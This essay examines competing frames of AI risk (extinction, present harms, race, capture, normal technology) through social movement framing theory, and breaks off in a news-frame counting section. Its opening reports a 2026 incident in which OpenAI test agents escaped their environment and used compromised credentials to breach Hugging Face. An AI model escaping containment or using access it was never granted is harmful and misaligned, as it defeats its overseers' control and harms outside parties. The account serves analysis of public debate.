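# Competing descriptions of AI risk: how advocates, developers and governments contest what the problem is

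## The main descriptions of AI risk and who offers them

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence causes or may cause, from wrongful arrests after a faulty face match to human extinction. Much of the public argument among researchers, campaigners, companies and governments is about how to describe the danger: what it consists of, who causes it and what would reduce it. Social scientists study such arguments as contests between frames.

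A security incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on how an AI risk is described. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack vulnerable software. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. They got out of the test environment onto the internet, obtained compromised credentials and used them to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

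TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the incident as a loss of control. Observers told Booth that it was the first real-world case of something researchers had long feared, and many called it a "warning shot". OpenAI adopted the phrase too, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Anyone who accepts this description will want better ways to control capable systems. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported.

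The second description treats AI risk as a failure of company management. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own disclosures to set out a 64-day sequence of events. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and did not shut it down. A monitoring alert followed on June 27, and staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 another alert revealed that someone or something had gained administrator-level access to an internal tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and restarted the tests on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI did not shut down the research models until July 23, and on July 29 it found one last copy still running. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these are ordinary safeguard failures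 for which regulators can hold a company to account, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk giving the company a defence.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, offered a third reading in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He described the announcement as part of a publicity campaign that OpenAI began in 2019, when it withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Thickstun said that calling the technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and so deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". On this view, the sensible response is to discount the warnings and withhold special treatment.

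None of the three accounts denies the break-in. They part over what the break-in is a case of.

### Frames and facts

A frame is a description of an issue that selects some of its features and so implies what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do. A framing contest occurs when actors publicly promote rival frames of the same issue. A counter-frame is meant to rebut, replace or discredit an existing frame. One example is the article by Nguyen and colleagues, written against the phrase "rogue agents". Researchers use the term "resonance" for how credible and important a frame seems to its audience.

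A frame differs from a factual claim. The statement that OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 is a factual claim, and the company's records can confirm it. Two people can agree on every date in the timeline and still frame the restart differently, one as a story about machines escaping their restraints and the other as a story about managers overriding an alarm.

Frames still depend partly on facts. Nguyen and colleagues also assert that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, and their frame would be much weaker if this factual claim proved false. The report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that reviewed the incident, does not settle the point because it does not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

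### Six frames in circulation

Most public statements about AI risk use one or more of the frames below. The table gives the typical form of each, but few speakers use only one.

| Frame | The problem | Who is to blame | The remedy | Typical advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity | Developers racing one another | Research on control; international limits or a halt | AI safety organisations, many senior AI scientists, some heads of AI companies |
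| Present harms | Bias, surveillance, exploited labour, concentrated corporate power | Those who build and deploy the systems | Transparency, liability, a say for the people affected | AI ethics researchers, civil-rights groups |
| Everyday harms | Threats to jobs, children, relationships, household bills and local environments | Companies that sell AI products and build data centres | Protection for children and workers; local limits on construction | Parents' groups, unions, local campaigners |
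| Race | Losing to a rival nation | Regulators who slow down builders at home | Fewer rules, faster building | Governments, investors, some developers |
| Capture | Warnings about AI help large developers obtain rules that shut out competitors | Large developers | Discount the warnings; refuse special status | Open-source developers, start-up investors, some academics |
| Normal technology | Accidents, misuse and inequality, as with earlier technologies | People and institutions that use AI badly | Resilience and ordinary regulation | Some computer scientists and legal scholars |

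The best-known text of the extinction frame is one sentence long. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives had declared "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The statement describes a problem without blaming anyone for it, and proposes no remedy beyond making it a priority. The organisers kept it short deliberately. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help.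 The absence of blame probably explains how the heads of three AI companies could sign beside Bengio, who two months earlier had signed a letter asking companies like theirs to pause.

That earlier letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper, had described the dangers of large language models, and its authors replied to the letter within days. Their reply, published on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), is a short statement of the present-harms frame. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They held the companies building the systems responsible: "Accountability properly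 lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and for a say for those most affected, including gig workers, artists and the people paid to filter disturbing outputs. An essay in Scientific American later used the same frame to criticize the extinction statement, presenting wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft as the real threat.

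The everyday-harms frame shares some facts with this one, but its victim is the reader or the reader's family. TechRadar framed the Hugging Face incident this way in the headline *'An agent could be instructed to dox a former romantic partner'* (to dox someone is to publish their private details). A headline is too short to represent a frame fully, but this one clearly shows the shift from an attack on a company that most people have never heard of to something a former partner could do to them.

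The clearest short statement of the race frame is a 2025 American executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), quote its call to "act decisively to retain global leadership" and interpret the order as treating regulation as a possible obstacle to American supremacy. In this frame, the danger is what a rival might do with a lead, and caution at home is part of the problem.

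Thickstun's comment on OpenAI expresses the capture frame. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the arguments behind it. Talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It can encourage red tape that only large firms can afford. It also lets executives call for regulation of future machines while avoiding rules on pay, privacy and copyright today. These arguments concern who benefits from a warning, and a company can benefit from a true warning as well as a false one. The capture frame is therefore a reason to check what developers claim about their systems, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true.

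It is also hard to reconcile with the charge that "rogue" is an excuse, because OpenAI could not take credit for a fearsome product without also accepting blame for the attack. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed by Straight Arrow, thought the company managed some of both, gaining an air of science fiction while the blame shifted to the model. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) attributed the panicked early reactions to a willingness to accept the industry's account, and argued that the agents had simply not been properly restricted. In the same Straight Arrow article, however, a Hugging Face co-founder described how OpenAI came forward to take responsibility, though taking responsibility for the models falls short of taking responsibility for the decision to restart the tests.

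The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the last of the six frames in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also call it a frame, and they explicitly divide it into a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description and prediction are factual claims that can turn out wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that large economic effects will take decades, because invention, product development and adoption can each happen only so fast. They compare AI to electricity, whose productivity benefits did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. They prescribe treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their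 control, and argue that this requires no drastic policies.

They recommend resilience against catastrophic misuse, meaning defences spread across society. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls the main alternative, nonproliferation, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, expected their slogan to become a catchphrase and to produce "constructive misinterpretation". The reviewer also pointed out that the case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, labour displacement or other harms of the AI people already use.

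### Three manifestos and what they leave out

Oldenburg and Papyshev divide the field into three broader groups: existential-risk proponents, accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible) and critical AI scholars. They chose one manifesto-style text for each group and compared the three texts along four dimensions. "The Problem" represents the existential-risk proponents. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they describe as the largest and most established organisation on existential risk. The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents the accelerationists, and DAIR's "Research Philosophy" represents the critical scholars.

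- **Vision of the future.** MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, to wipe out humanity. Andreessen expects abundance. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and counts a refusal to build as a legitimate choice.
- **Social order and values.** In MIRI's account everyone eventually loses, and the labs are not taking the problem seriously. Andreessen credits progress to entrepreneurs and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants the communities it studies to share in the design of research and to receive pay for it.
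- **Role of science and technology.** MIRI fears that AI will take over research itself. Andreessen sees technology as the solution to every material problem, while for DAIR its worth depends on who uses it and how.
- **Determinism or agency.** MIRI sees a narrow window for a global "off switch", Andreessen trusts markets, and DAIR looks to organised communities.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups share a deterministic outlook, in which the future is fixed unless people adopt the group's own remedy. This description fits MIRI and Andreessen better than it fits DAIR. The 2023 reply on DAIR's site rejects the idea that the race to build larger systems is "a preordained path" and attributes the race to decisions driven by profit. Oldenburg and Papyshev grant that DAIR explicitly challenges determinism, but they infer a deterministic outlook from its view that inequality will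 persist unless people resist. By that standard nearly every warning is deterministic, since a warning is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts.

The choice of texts matters more than the choice of dimensions. MIRI wants development halted, so an analysis that treats MIRI as representative of everyone worried about extinction leaves out the company heads who signed the 2023 statement and kept building AI. Andreessen is one investor. DAIR's document is about how to do research well, so little can be inferred from its omission of extinction. The sample includes no developer, union or parents' group, and no text that takes the normal-technology view. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and leave open how such ideas reach policymakers. They also argue for "pragmatic" governance that responds to observed outcomes, which makes them participants in the contest as well as observers.

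### The safety camp and the ethics camp

Journalists and researchers often reduce these descriptions to two camps, a picture that Bristow and colleagues describe and challenge. In it, "AI ethics" people care about present bias and exploitation, see the causes as social and dismiss talk of powerful AI as hype. "AI safety" or "alignment" people care about future extinction, see the causes as technical and believe the hype.

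They object first to the labels "near-term" and "long-term," because discrimination will be around for a long time and control problems may do serious damage within a decade. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police tool is not a safety matter for the person it misidentifies. They also point out that both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies.

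Documents from the period support this. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that the harms already felt across the world must be addressed. DAIR, in its reply to the pause letter, endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention.

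Still, the caricature has a basis. Bristow and colleagues trace the disagreement to how likely each side thinks it is that AI will become uncontrollable. The alignment side generally thinks continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while the ethics side puts the chance of this in the foreseeable future near zero. These estimates influence much else, including how urgent each side considers the problem, where it wants money to go and whether it thinks the other side is arguing in good faith. The sides also differ in their values, as the alignment side tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, and the ethics side tends to put the worst-off first. Bristow and colleagues aim to bring the two sides together. They relied on published arguments and did not survey anyone, so they cannot say how many researchers fit either stereotype.

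Labels make it even harder to sort people by their views, because opponents often choose them. Such labels show which side the speaker is on but little about the person described. People who fear extinction seldom call themselves "doomers", a word mostly used by those who disagree with them. "Accelerationist" is also often an opponent's word for anyone who resists regulation, although some technologists call themselves "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" and "communists".

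Manifestos and open letters show which frames exist and how their makers put them together. Researchers have to count texts to find out how common a frame is, and read a company's or government's documents closely to see how it adapts a frame to its purposes. Records of legislative fights show which frames people choose when they have something to lose, and following a dispute day by day shows how they answer one another. Experiments can test whether any of this changes minds. But people can agree with a message without acting on it, so researchers also need message tests and data on organised groups to find out who will give a cause time, money or a vote.

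## What social movement theory says about frames and counter-frames

Sociologists who study social movements have long distinguished between getting people to agree with a cause and getting them to act for it. Bert Klandermans called the first "consensus mobilization" and the second "action mobilization". Framing theory tries to explain how activists do both. Its standard overview is *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000) by Robert Benford and David Snow, who helped found the field and are frank about its gaps.

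The idea of a frame comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974), where it means a scheme of interpretation that lets a person recognise and label what is happening. A shove can be an assault, a joke or part of a rugby match, and an onlooker usually knows which without having to think about it. Snow, Rochford, Worden and Benford applied the idea to social movements in a 1986 article. Before then, researchers had mostly treated activists' beliefs as fixed background or dismissed them as irrelevant. Benford and Snow found one reference to frames and movements in the index *Sociological Abstracts* for 1986, and 43 for 1998.

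Media researchers mostly use the definition of a frame that Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave in a 1993 article. He wrote that a frame can promote a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Sociologists who study social movements add that activists build frames for a purpose, which is to win over possible supporters and bystanders and to discourage opponents. They call these "collective action frames".

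A frame is narrower than an ideology, which is a broad and lasting set of beliefs. For example, Marc Andreessen's description of AI regulators as obstacles to progress is a frame that draws on his ideological faith in markets.

### Diagnosis, remedy and a call to act

In a 1988 article, Snow and Benford divided framing into three core tasks. Activists have to explain what is wrong and who or what is to blame (diagnostic framing), what should happen instead (prognostic framing), and why the listener should take part (motivational framing).

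People who agree on a problem can still disagree about its cause. Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose members all feared nuclear war but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or one or both of the superpowers. People who fear AI can blame a similar range of causes. Their choice affects which remedies they accept, since a campaigner who blames the profit motive will distrust any remedy that leaves the companies in charge. People also don't always direct their anger at those they blame. Klandermans and colleagues surveyed farmers in the Netherlands and Spain and found that Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

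The diagnosis tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable, although Benford and Snow treat this as an open question, with a few case studies in support. People who agree on the diagnosis can still pursue different remedies. Herbert Haines found that American opponents of the death penalty had split into one wing that wanted to abolish it and another that worked to save individual clients. The two wings still dealt with each other and recognised that they needed each other.

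Motivational framing is the hardest framing task for anyone warning of a catastrophe. Benford identified four kinds of reason that disarmament activists gave for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and people had a duty to act. The more activists stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat, the less they believed they could do anything about it. They coped by appealing to duty. The extinction frame seems to face the same difficulty, because someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years has little reason to think that writing to a senator will help, however much they care. Benford's evidence comes from a single movement, however, so the pattern may not carry over unchanged.

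### Fitting a frame to an audience

The 1986 article describes four kinds of frame alignment, its term for linking a movement's interests and interpretations with those of the people it hopes to recruit or raise money from.

Frame bridging connects compatible frames that have had no organisational link. In the late 1980s, West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund tied their case to the concerns of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the campaign, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, as long as people find the connections between the problems plausible. The statement against AI harms that Timnit Gebru signed alongside researchers from Google DeepMind is a small example.

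Frame amplification strengthens a value or belief the audience already holds. It is especially useful to groups whose views offend most people. Mitch Berbrier found that white separatists in the United States had begun to speak of "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation" to shed the stigma of white supremacy. Officials who promote the race frame also rely on amplification. Americans already want their country to lead, so these officials only have to persuade them that it might fall behind in AI.

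In frame extension, activists take up issues outside their original concern because possible supporters care about them. An organisation founded to prevent human extinction would extend its frame if it began campaigning about chatbots and children. Researchers have found that extension often starts quarrels within a movement over purity and turf. Members can also extend a frame themselves. Sarah Babb's study of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886 shows that members stretched the movement's frame in a direction its leaders found unpalatable, and the movement became less stable. In an AI safety group, the founders may regard the new issue as a distraction, and the parents the group hopes to attract may doubt that it cares about their children.

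Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. In a study of a Black feminist collective, Aaronette White described how members set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape, using FBI statistics and social science to make their case believable. Anyone who wants the public to see AI as something that could resist human control, rather than as a product, is attempting a transformation. This is probably the most demanding of the four frame alignment processes, because the activist cannot simply build on what people already think. Benford and Snow found few studies that dealt with it explicitly.

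### What makes a frame resonate

Snow and Benford argued that a frame's resonance depends on its credibility and its importance to the audience, and later work divides each of these into three components. Benford and Snow introduce nearly every proposition about these components with the word "hypothetically". Their caution is justified because most of the supporting evidence comes from case studies.

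Consistency, the first component of credibility, means that a group's claims agree with one another and with its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion organisation, described its protests as nonviolent direct action while using tactics that broke with traditional nonviolent philosophy. Victoria Johnson concluded that this contradiction limited its chances of wider support. In China in 1989, ordinary citizens saw that student protesters behaved as they said they would, while officials' policies did not match their claims. Jiping Zuo and Benford counted this among the reasons the democracy movement spread so fast.

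The second component, fit with evidence, requires something in the world that the audience can take as a sign that a claim is true, even if the claim is false. The Chinese students could point to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as proof that a communist state could change. The members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group, believed that a spacecraft was travelling behind a comet to collect them, and they killed themselves to board it. The evidence they saw for this persuaded almost nobody else. A frame has to be believable to the people it is meant for, and a movement whose evidence convinces only a small circle will struggle to grow.

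Credibility also depends on the speaker's standing. Peace groups in the 1980s invited former defence insiders, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to their rallies and press conferences. Of credibility's components, standing has the best experimental support, because social psychologists had already shown that status and knowledge of the subject make speakers more persuasive.

A frame's importance to an audience depends partly on centrality, or how high the values it appeals to rank in people's lives. Benford and Snow knew of no direct test of how much centrality matters compared with the other factors. They cited indirect support from a study of conservative Protestants who organised against pornography, and a few other studies that appeared to confirm that centrality matters.

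A frame fits with experience when people recognise it from daily life. Alena Heitlinger used this idea to explain why feminist frames did poorly in the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Under communism, women had worked long hours in jobs they had not chosen and then done the housework. The unpopular party that imposed this had called it equality, so many women rejected equality as a goal. In *What strikes the responsive chord*, Ketelaars (2016) tested the effect of this fit with survey data on protest participants. Frames about everyday life resonated more than abstract, technical or distant ones. Frames also resonated more when they blamed a specific person or organisation rather than a general actor or an intangible cause. The respondents had already turned up to protest, so the results may not hold for people who stayed at home.

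The last component is fit with the audience's stories, which the literature calls narrative fidelity or cultural resonance. Scott Davies described how campaigners for public funding of religious schools in Ontario drew on two national stories. They presented religion as a culture in need of protection, which suited the newer story of Canadian multiculturalism, and they appealed to an older story about individual freedom by arguing that parents should be able to choose their children's school.

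### The extinction statement, component by component

Analyzing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement with these components produces guesses about how an audience would respond, which only research on real audiences can check.

The signatories completed only part of the three core tasks. They named a danger but no culprit, proposed making the danger a priority, and gave readers nothing to do. In Benford's terms, they stressed severity but did not address efficacy. That may not have troubled the organisers, who wanted to build consensus first by making it easier for people to voice concern.

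The statement's consistency is mixed. A single sentence can hardly contradict itself, but the company heads who signed it kept building the technology. Readers may ask why anyone would build something that could kill everyone. A company may expect others to build such systems anyway and think it safer to be among the leaders. That reasoning is coherent, but the statement is too short to explain it. Yoshua Bengio's signature did not raise the same question, because he had already called for a pause.

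The signatories' frame had a weak fit with the evidence in May 2023. They could offer arguments and expert judgement, but no example of an AI system escaping its makers' control and doing serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened their case because many observers called it a loss of control. But a breach of one company's servers falls far short of human extinction. Others can also interpret the event differently, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they used the same facts to blame OpenAI's managers.

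The statement's greatest strength is the standing of its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were eminent scientists, and the company heads knew the technology from the inside, much as the peace movement's admiral knew the weapons. But the company heads also had an interest in the technology, which lets supporters of the capture frame dismiss the warning as self-serving. That charge has more force against an executive than against an academic, so including both probably helped with some readers and hurt with others.

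Centrality also looks strong, because few values matter more to people than staying alive and keeping their children alive. But everyone in the argument shares these values, including people who want AI developed faster, some of whom say that AI will cure diseases or protect the country. An appeal to survival therefore gets attention without giving the audience a reason to choose one side over the other.

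The statement is weakest on fit with experience. Nobody has lived through an extinction, and most people who use AI know it as a chatbot that drafts emails and makes mistakes. By contrast, a parent who worries about a child's attachment to a chatbot can check at home whether the worry is justified. Ketelaars's results suggest that naming no culprit also weakens the statement. But developers probably would not have signed a statement that blamed them, so improving it on this component would have weakened it on another.

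The frame fits familiar stories well. The organisers compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and in May 2023 most readers had recently lived through a pandemic. People also know films and novels about machines that turn on their makers, but the same films make it easy for sceptics to dismiss the whole idea as science fiction.

On this reading, the statement should be better at winning agreement than at moving people to act. But the theory does not weight its components, so it cannot be used to determine whether the support of famous scientists makes up for the fact that nobody has experienced the danger.

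### Counter-frames and the replies to them

Activists rarely make their case unopposed. Benford and Snow describe framing as a contested process in which opponents attack a movement's account of the problem and its remedy. The movement then tries to limit or reverse the damage, which Benford and Snow call reframing. In a 2003 chapter on contests over public problems, Benford and Scott Hunt sorted the opponents' counter-frames into four types, and the argument over AI risk has examples of each.

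An opponent can deny the problem. Many people on the ethics side respond to the extinction frame this way, putting the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future near zero. An opponent can also accept that something is wrong but blame another cause, as Nguyen and colleagues did in answer to talk of rogue agents. Others accept the diagnosis but attack the remedy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, accept that people could misuse AI badly but reject nonproliferation as the answer. Finally, an opponent can attack the character of the people making the claim, as John Thickstun did when he described OpenAI's warnings as publicity. Calling someone a "doomer" is the same kind of attack.

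An older scheme by Peter Ibarra and John Kitsuse classifies opponents' responses differently. In a summary quoted by Hudson (2015), in *Counter-rhetorics and sympathetic strategies…*, opponents either deny that a condition is a problem or use "sympathetic" counter-rhetoric, accepting some or all of the problem but still blocking the request for action. The second category helps in interpreting statements by companies and governments. For example, an official who says that AI could be dangerous but opposes every proposed rule has conceded the point campaigners worked hardest to establish while refusing all the action they requested.

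How a movement can reply depends on what its opponents have attacked. If opponents deny that the problem exists, activists need evidence, which is why the collective that White studied cited the FBI. Attacks on a remedy often push activists to explain their proposals more clearly, although they can also put activists on the defensive for a time. When opponents blame a different cause, activists can sometimes add it to their own account. For example, a campaigner who fears extinction could accept every date in Nguyen and colleagues' timeline and reply that companies racing each other will keep overriding alarms, and that humans will lose control as a result.

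Attacks on character are harder to answer with facts. During the Persian Gulf War, American peace activists responded to doubts about their credibility by publicising their organisations' credentials. The Chinese students of 1989 expected officials to call them counter-revolutionaries who wanted turmoil, so they asked for reform and drew on Chinese traditions of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community. According to *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (Benford, 1997), their use of these traditions made it difficult for the authorities to discredit their motives. This did not stop the authorities from crushing the movement.

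Some of the most persistent disputes are among people on the same side. In the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, Benford found that activists disagreed both about what was real and about how to present it to attract the most people. The ethics and safety camps in AI have the first kind of disagreement when they dispute whether AI could become uncontrollable. Two people who both fear extinction may have the second kind if they disagree about whether to mention it to a voter who is worried about her job, and research on AI will not settle that.

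### The circularity problem

Explaining a campaign's success by its resonant frame is circular if the only evidence of resonance is that the campaign succeeded. Benford criticized his own field for this reasoning. "We tend to work backward from successful mobilization to the framings activists proffered," he wrote, adding that researchers had not shown that frames affect mobilization at all. Three years later, Benford and Snow conceded that studies of framing contests explained little about who wins, beyond "stating or implying the tautology" that the winners had the most resonant frames.

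Because the six components have no weights, an analyst can use them to explain any outcome. In the worked example above, the analyst could have credited the signatories' expertise if governments had agreed to halt AI development in 2024, but since they did not, the analyst can blame the frame's distance from everyday experience.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring resonance separately from success, as Ketelaars tried to do with a survey. Heitlinger's work on Czech feminism also helps, because it examines a frame that failed, and studies of failure are rare. A third approach is to compare many groups. Daniel Cress and Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led the groups to achieve their aims. A robust diagnosis or remedy, or both, was the most common condition across the six, and no other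 condition appeared in more than three. The findings are evidence that framing, in the form of well-developed diagnoses and remedies, matters to results. They don't show that resonance with an audience produced those results, and the sample of 15 organisations is small.

Terence McDonnell, Christopher Bail and Iddo Tavory revised the concept more fundamentally in *A Theory of Resonance* (2017). They reject the assumption that a message resonates because it matches what people already believe. They argue that people experience resonance when a message gives them a new way to work out a practical problem they face, so a message that merely repeats the familiar may not resonate. Before the outcome is known, researchers can therefore check whether people use the message to think through a difficulty of their own. But this also makes resonance harder to measure, because it depends on who is listening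 and what problems they have at the time. Scholars still debate the concept, and *The revival of “resonance” in cultural sociology* (2025) discusses it as a metaphor that they both use and abuse.

### Frames as fixed objects

Benford also complained that his colleagues were collecting frames. He listed dozens that they had named, including a "killer drunk" frame, a "devil's bargain" frame and, decades before the present argument about AI, a "runaway technology" frame. Each may have suited the study it came from, but together they were a catalogue, and "frame" had become a cliché. Cataloguing frames encourages researchers to treat them as things that exist apart from the people who use them. Researchers then write that a movement "frames" an issue, when only people can do that, and they describe people without emotions, whom Benford compared to Spock in *Star Trek*.

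A list of AI frames can mislead in the same way, by suggesting that each speaker keeps to one frame. The same executive may warn of extinction before a legislature and of foreign rivals before investors. Researchers can correct for this by studying framing as it happens. Stephen Ellingson studied the argument over abolitionism in Cincinnati before and after the riots it provoked. He found that the early rhetoric helped make the riots possible and that the riots then changed which arguments people could make persuasively. A frame for AI that worked before the Hugging Face break-in may likewise work differently after it.

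Benford also charges framing research with elite bias, a related problem that is harder to avoid. Researchers usually interview leading activists, read newspapers or analyse documents that movements produce, and all three sources over-represent leaders. William Gamson instead held 37 group conversations with 188 working-class people for his book *Talking Politics*, and listened to how they made sense of public issues. Such work takes a lot of time, which may explain why most studies of framing still rely on documents.

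### Power and access to an audience

A good frame is of little use to activists if no one hears them. Hardnack (2019) argues that framing researchers tend to ignore capitalism's relationship to social movements. He wants them to place frames within the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's theory of hegemony, which explains how a ruling group keeps power by getting others to accept its view of the world as common sense. Writing about the American peace movement in *A Typology of Oppositional Knowledge*, Coy, Woehrle and Maney (2008) argue that the political language of powerful institutions justifies official policy and makes dissent seem illegitimate, so activists have to overcome this before they can persuade many people.

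The American civil rights movement is the most awkward case for framing theory. Steve Valocchi found that its rights frame, which looks like a model of cultural resonance, prevailed over rival frames inside the movement for other reasons: who controlled the funding, and which organisations political elites favoured or repressed. Benford and Snow report this finding themselves and accept that institutional elites affect how far a frame resonates. The theory therefore allows for the influence of power, but it lacked a way to measure it.

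Discursive opportunity refers to the conditions in public debate that help some messages spread and hold others back. Ruud Koopmans, in *Movements and media* (2004), points out that the media have space for only a few of the many messages competing for attention, and he names three things that decide which ones spread. Visibility is how much the mass media cover a message. Resonance, in his narrower sense, is how much other people react to it, including allies, opponents and officials. Legitimacy is the share of those reactions that are supportive. Researchers can measure all three from newspapers without knowing whether the campaign succeeded.

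*Discursive opportunities and the evolution of right-wing violence in Germany* (Koopmans and Olzak, 2004) uses this approach to explain how attacks on different target groups varied across the German states and over time. The visibility, resonance and legitimacy of right-wing violence in public debate affected how often such attacks occurred. Koopmans et al. (2008) applied the same approach to the sudden rise of the Dutch populist Pim Fortuyn, using newspapers, opinion polls and statistical models that account for the order of events. The same three conditions affected both his support among voters and the attention he received from the media. These studies avoid circular reasoning better than most because they measure the opportunity and the outcome separately. They are still observational, so some outside event could have raised both a politician's coverage and his poll numbers.

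Koopmans's definitions also imply that an opponent who uses a counter-frame to attack a message reduces its legitimacy but increases its resonance, because he counts any reaction, including an attack, as resonance. This gives both sides a reason to leave some claims unanswered. For example, a critic who writes a long rebuttal of the extinction statement may introduce it to readers who had never heard of it.

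Myra Marx Ferree asked whether activists should always want their arguments to resonate. In a 2003 comparison of abortion debates in the United States and Germany, she found that each country's legal and political institutions, especially its constitutional court rulings, made some arguments easier to make than others. Some feminists knew this and chose the harder arguments anyway, because the easier ones left out people or goals they cared about. Ferree called this choosing radicalism over resonance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for a halt to AI development may be a similar choice, since a group that wants a halt gains little from public support for a milder proposal.

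Access also makes the extinction statement harder to interpret. Its signatories had great expertise, but they were also famous, and newspapers around the world report what famous people say. Analysts who attribute the statement's influence to the signatories' credibility cannot easily tell whether readers trusted them or just heard from them more often than from anyone else. A parents' group with an equally good statement would have struggled to get a fraction of the coverage. Editors also have less control over access than they did when Koopmans developed his theory. Wahlström and Törnberg (2021) argue in *Social Media Mechanisms for Right-Wing Political Violence in the 21st Century* that researchers need a broader measure of discursive opportunity because the original studies date from before social media dominated public debate.

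## Counting frames in news, public talk and policymakers' statements

To measure how common a frame is, researchers must first decide what counts as a use of it. The simplest method is to search for a list of words or phrases. For example, an article that mentions AI and contains the phrase "arms race" might count as a use of the race frame. Newer methods use software that labels who does what in a sentence, or language models that pick out a speaker's argument.

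Any of these methods can mark a text that doesn't use the frame or miss one that does. Precision is the share of marked texts that use the frame. Recall is the share of texts using the frame that the method finds. Searching for a few unmistakable phrases gives high precision and low recall, while searching for a long list of ordinary words tends to do the opposite. Researchers estimate both measures by reading a sample of the texts, although careful readers sometimes disagree about which frame a text uses.

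### Keyword queries

Researchers were already running large keyword counts of AI frames before ChatGPT. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched for four frames in 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. "Competition" presents AI development as a race between countries or companies, and "Killer Robots" is about weapons that choose their own targets. In "World Without Work" machines replace human labour, and in "Economic Gold Rush" AI makes the world much richer.

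| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Peak year, as a share of AI articles | Share of uses from three press-release services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 | 30% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 2015 | 11% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 2018 | 45% |
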